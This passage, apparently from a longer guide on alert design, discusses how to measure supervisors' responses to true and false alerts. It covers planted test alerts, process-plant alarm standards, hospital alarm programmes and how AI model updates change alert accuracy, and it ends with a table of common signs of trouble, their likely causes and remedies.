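Missing or slower responses to true alerts are better evidence of a problem, because the supervisor was supposed to act on those alerts. The designer should measure responses to true and false alerts separately, since an overall average can change just because the mix of alerts has changed. An average response time that covers only answered alerts can even improve when supervisors stop answering the ones that used to take them longest. The most useful figure is the share of true alerts that supervisors answer in time to prevent harm.

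A fall in that share could still be due to distrust, habituation or overload. Ndichu and colleagues suggest tracking the share of alerts on which analysts never make a decision, and how much less accurate their decisions become during a shift. The second measure could help to separate tiredness from distrust, because rest won't restore trust in the alerts. Few of the 87 main studies in their survey tested a system in a working security centre, so there is little evidence of how well such measures work in practice.

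Silenced alerts need to be counted separately because they may not appear in the response figures. Operators in process plants can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it temporarily. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists shelved alarms among the measures to track and describes time limits after which they return automatically. The supposedly temporary block on Guam's altitude warning lasted two and a half years, and a time limit might have ended it sooner.

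### Planted alerts

If true alerts are very rare, an employer could wait years to find out whether supervisors still respond to them. It is quicker to plant cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command that could not run. A planted case must be harmless however the supervisor responds, which is easy with an X-ray reading but much harder with a moving car.

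Planted alerts can reduce credibility if supervisors count them as false. Adding 20 tests to the 543 alerts in the example would lower the apparent PPV only from 8.3% to 8.0%. But if an alert sounds ten times a year and is true nine times, a monthly test would lower its apparent PPV from 90% to 41%. Planted alerts therefore reduce credibility most for alerts that seldom sound, which are also the ones they are most useful for testing. The damage may be smaller if the planted case contains a realistic error and supervisors get credit for finding it, since the alert will then have been worth answering.

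Tests can also upset people. Nautilus reports that in Carnation, where the dam siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test. Another sets a timer for two minutes before it, to be less agitated when the siren sounds. Announced tests like these can show that a siren works, but it takes an unannounced test to show how people respond when they aren't expecting it. Unannounced tests may also lead someone to dismiss a real alert as another test. A reasonable compromise is to tell supervisors that tests take place, but not when, and to tell them it was a test as soon as they have responded.

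Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a design for cyber-defence on submarines that doesn't require fake alerts. Software handles many cases without showing them to the operator, but it records every hidden case for later audit and has the operator periodically review a sample of cases. If the sample included randomly chosen silent cases, the reviews would also help estimate misses. The design is untested, and the reviews would take up some of the time it is meant to save.

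### Standards for process plants

The process industries have the most detailed published rules for managing alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the current edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, updated it in 2016, and has since begun a third revision. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISA-18.2 into an international standard, IEC 62682. Its second edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, lists an earlier edition of the IEC standard as relevant good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

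The IChemE Safety Centre summarises the benchmarks from these documents.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

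The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover before the next alarm. At Milford Haven, the two operators received alarms at a rate of 250 every ten minutes, or 125 each. A daily average can hide such a flood, because a system that gave 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day would still average one every ten minutes.

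The benchmarks are for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other users to adapt them. A remote agent who can answer a car's question in half a minute could handle far more than one request every ten minutes. The benchmarks also measure workload, not accuracy, so a plant could meet all four targets even if every alarm were false. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* advises companies to consider more than the number of alarms.

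Reviewing each alarm, which engineers call rationalisation, may be the most useful practice for designers of reliability alerts. According to ISA, the review determines the alarm's limit, the consequence it is meant to prevent, the operator's action, and the alarm's priority and class. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a response, so, as Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* puts it, "if an operator doesn't need to respond, then don't provide an alarm!" HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. A message that reads only "low confidence" would fail this review, but it could pass if the designer specified what the supervisor should check, how long the check takes and what to do if the machine is wrong.

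A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants with reasonable alarm rates start with "bad actors", the alarms that most often repeat unnecessarily. Engineers can estimate the effect of a proposed change by applying it to the past month's or year's alarm records. Like a silent trial, this shows how many alarms would remain, but not whether operators would respond to them better.

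The standards treat this work as a continuing cycle. A company first writes down its rules for alarms, then identifies, reviews, designs and installs each alarm. It monitors the alarms in operation and uses the results in the next review. It also requires formal approval for changes and carries out regular audits. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that any alarm system will deteriorate without this kind of management.

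### Whether hospital programmes improve responses

Hospitals try to reduce alarms by changing default settings and training nurses to adjust limits for each patient. Bråberg and colleagues cite a study in which such training reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue, but less fatigue doesn't necessarily mean that nurses reach patients in danger sooner. Similarly, the simulator experiment by Shanmugham and colleagues doesn't show that nurses addressed more of the necessary alarms.

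Training also can't work if nurses are unable to change the settings. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021), Sowan, Staggers and colleagues gave 30 intensive-care nurses at a US teaching hospital 40 tasks on the type of monitor they used at work. Only two of the tasks were completed by every nurse. Twenty-seven nurses could set blood-pressure limits for an individual patient, but only 16 could turn off irregular-heartbeat alarms, and only 15 could deal with a false heart-rhythm alarm. Sowan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which new default settings and standard training were not enough to make the alarm system safer. Nurses in that study said the monitors were too complicated to navigate.

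To find out whether a programme has worked, a hospital should separately count the alarms that require action and measure how many of them nurses answer in time, before and after the change. Suppose a ward cuts its alarms from 200 to 80 a day, and ten require action both before and after. If nurses answer seven of those ten in time in both periods, the programme has reduced interruptions but has not improved their response to danger. If only eight alarms require action after the change, and the patients are similar, the new settings may have silenced two that required action.

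### Restoring belief in an improved alert

Supervisors may be slow to change their behaviour even after a large improvement in the alerts. Suppose a supervisor has received the 543 alerts in the example, 45 of them true, and the designer then raises the PPV to 50%. If ignoring a true alert is four times as bad as making a needless check, the supervisor should answer alerts once they believe at least 20% are true. A supervisor who gives every alert equal weight, old or new, would need about 212 new alerts to reach that belief, which would take about 38,000 decisions at the new rate of 56 alerts per 10,000 decisions. One who judges by the last 20 alerts would need only about six new ones. Real supervisors could be anywhere in between, and someone who never finds out whether the ignored alerts were true may not notice the improvement at all.

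Experience with early ground-proximity warnings suggests that recovery can be slow. Even after design changes had almost eliminated nuisance warnings, the NTSB was still trying to correct pilots' habit of checking warnings before responding. The chemical-plant experiments are more encouraging because students' responses depended mainly on how many alarms they believed were true. Giving supervisors the new figures might therefore help, although the students had only about an hour of experience to weigh against what the experimenters told them.

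The designer can make the figures more convincing by showing supervisors what happened after recent alerts, including the ones they dismissed. If the improvement is large, giving the alert a new name and appearance may also keep people from judging it by the old one's record. But this will only work if the alert is better. If it isn't, supervisors would have good reason to doubt the next announcement too.

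### When an update changes the meaning of an alert

An update to an AI model can change the accuracy of every alert at once, even if nobody touches the thresholds, whereas engineers in a process plant can change the limit for one alarm without changing the others. Designers should therefore treat a model update as a change to the alert system and test it before release. They can run the old and new versions on the same saved cases, then have reviewers label samples of the new version's alerts and of the cases that triggered no alert. Recording the software version with each alert keeps results from different versions separate.

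Supervisors need to know how many alerts to expect after the update, what share will be true and which of their habits no longer make sense. If an update cut the machine's errors from 50 to 10, as in the earlier example, supervisors would learn from an accurate notice that the machine had improved but that only one alert in 50 would now be true. Many would reasonably stop checking the alerts, so the designer should adjust the threshold before sending the notice.

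Supervisors need an even clearer notice when an alert level becomes more accurate. If an update raised the share of yellow alerts that are true from 2.5% to 15%, supervisors who had learned to ignore them would need to be told directly to start checking them. Alternatively, the designer could move the more serious yellow alerts to a level that supervisors already respond to.

The following table lists common signs of trouble and their most likely causes, which are worth confirming before choosing a remedy.

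| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors dismiss most alerts, and reviewers find almost no true ones among them | Low PPV, but good judgement | Reduce false alerts to save time |
| Reviewers find many true alerts among those dismissed | Distrust, or a check that is slow or uninformative | Raise the PPV, improve the evidence and report outcomes |
| Responses to all alerts slow down at busy times | Overload | Add staff, or group alerts that share a cause |
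| Supervisors overlook an alert they say they believe | Habituation | Retire old alerts or vary how they look and sound |
| Supervisors notice an alert but hesitate | Unclear response or too little training | Specify the action and practise it |
| Supervisors often silence one alert | Nuisance alerts in a particular situation | Limit how long silencing lasts and fix the cause |
| Errors come to light that triggered no alert | Threshold too high, or a detector that can't recognise them | Label more silent cases, then lower the threshold or add information |
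| The number or accuracy of alerts changes after an update | A change in the machine's errors or the detector's scores | Label a new sample, reset the thresholds and tell supervisors |
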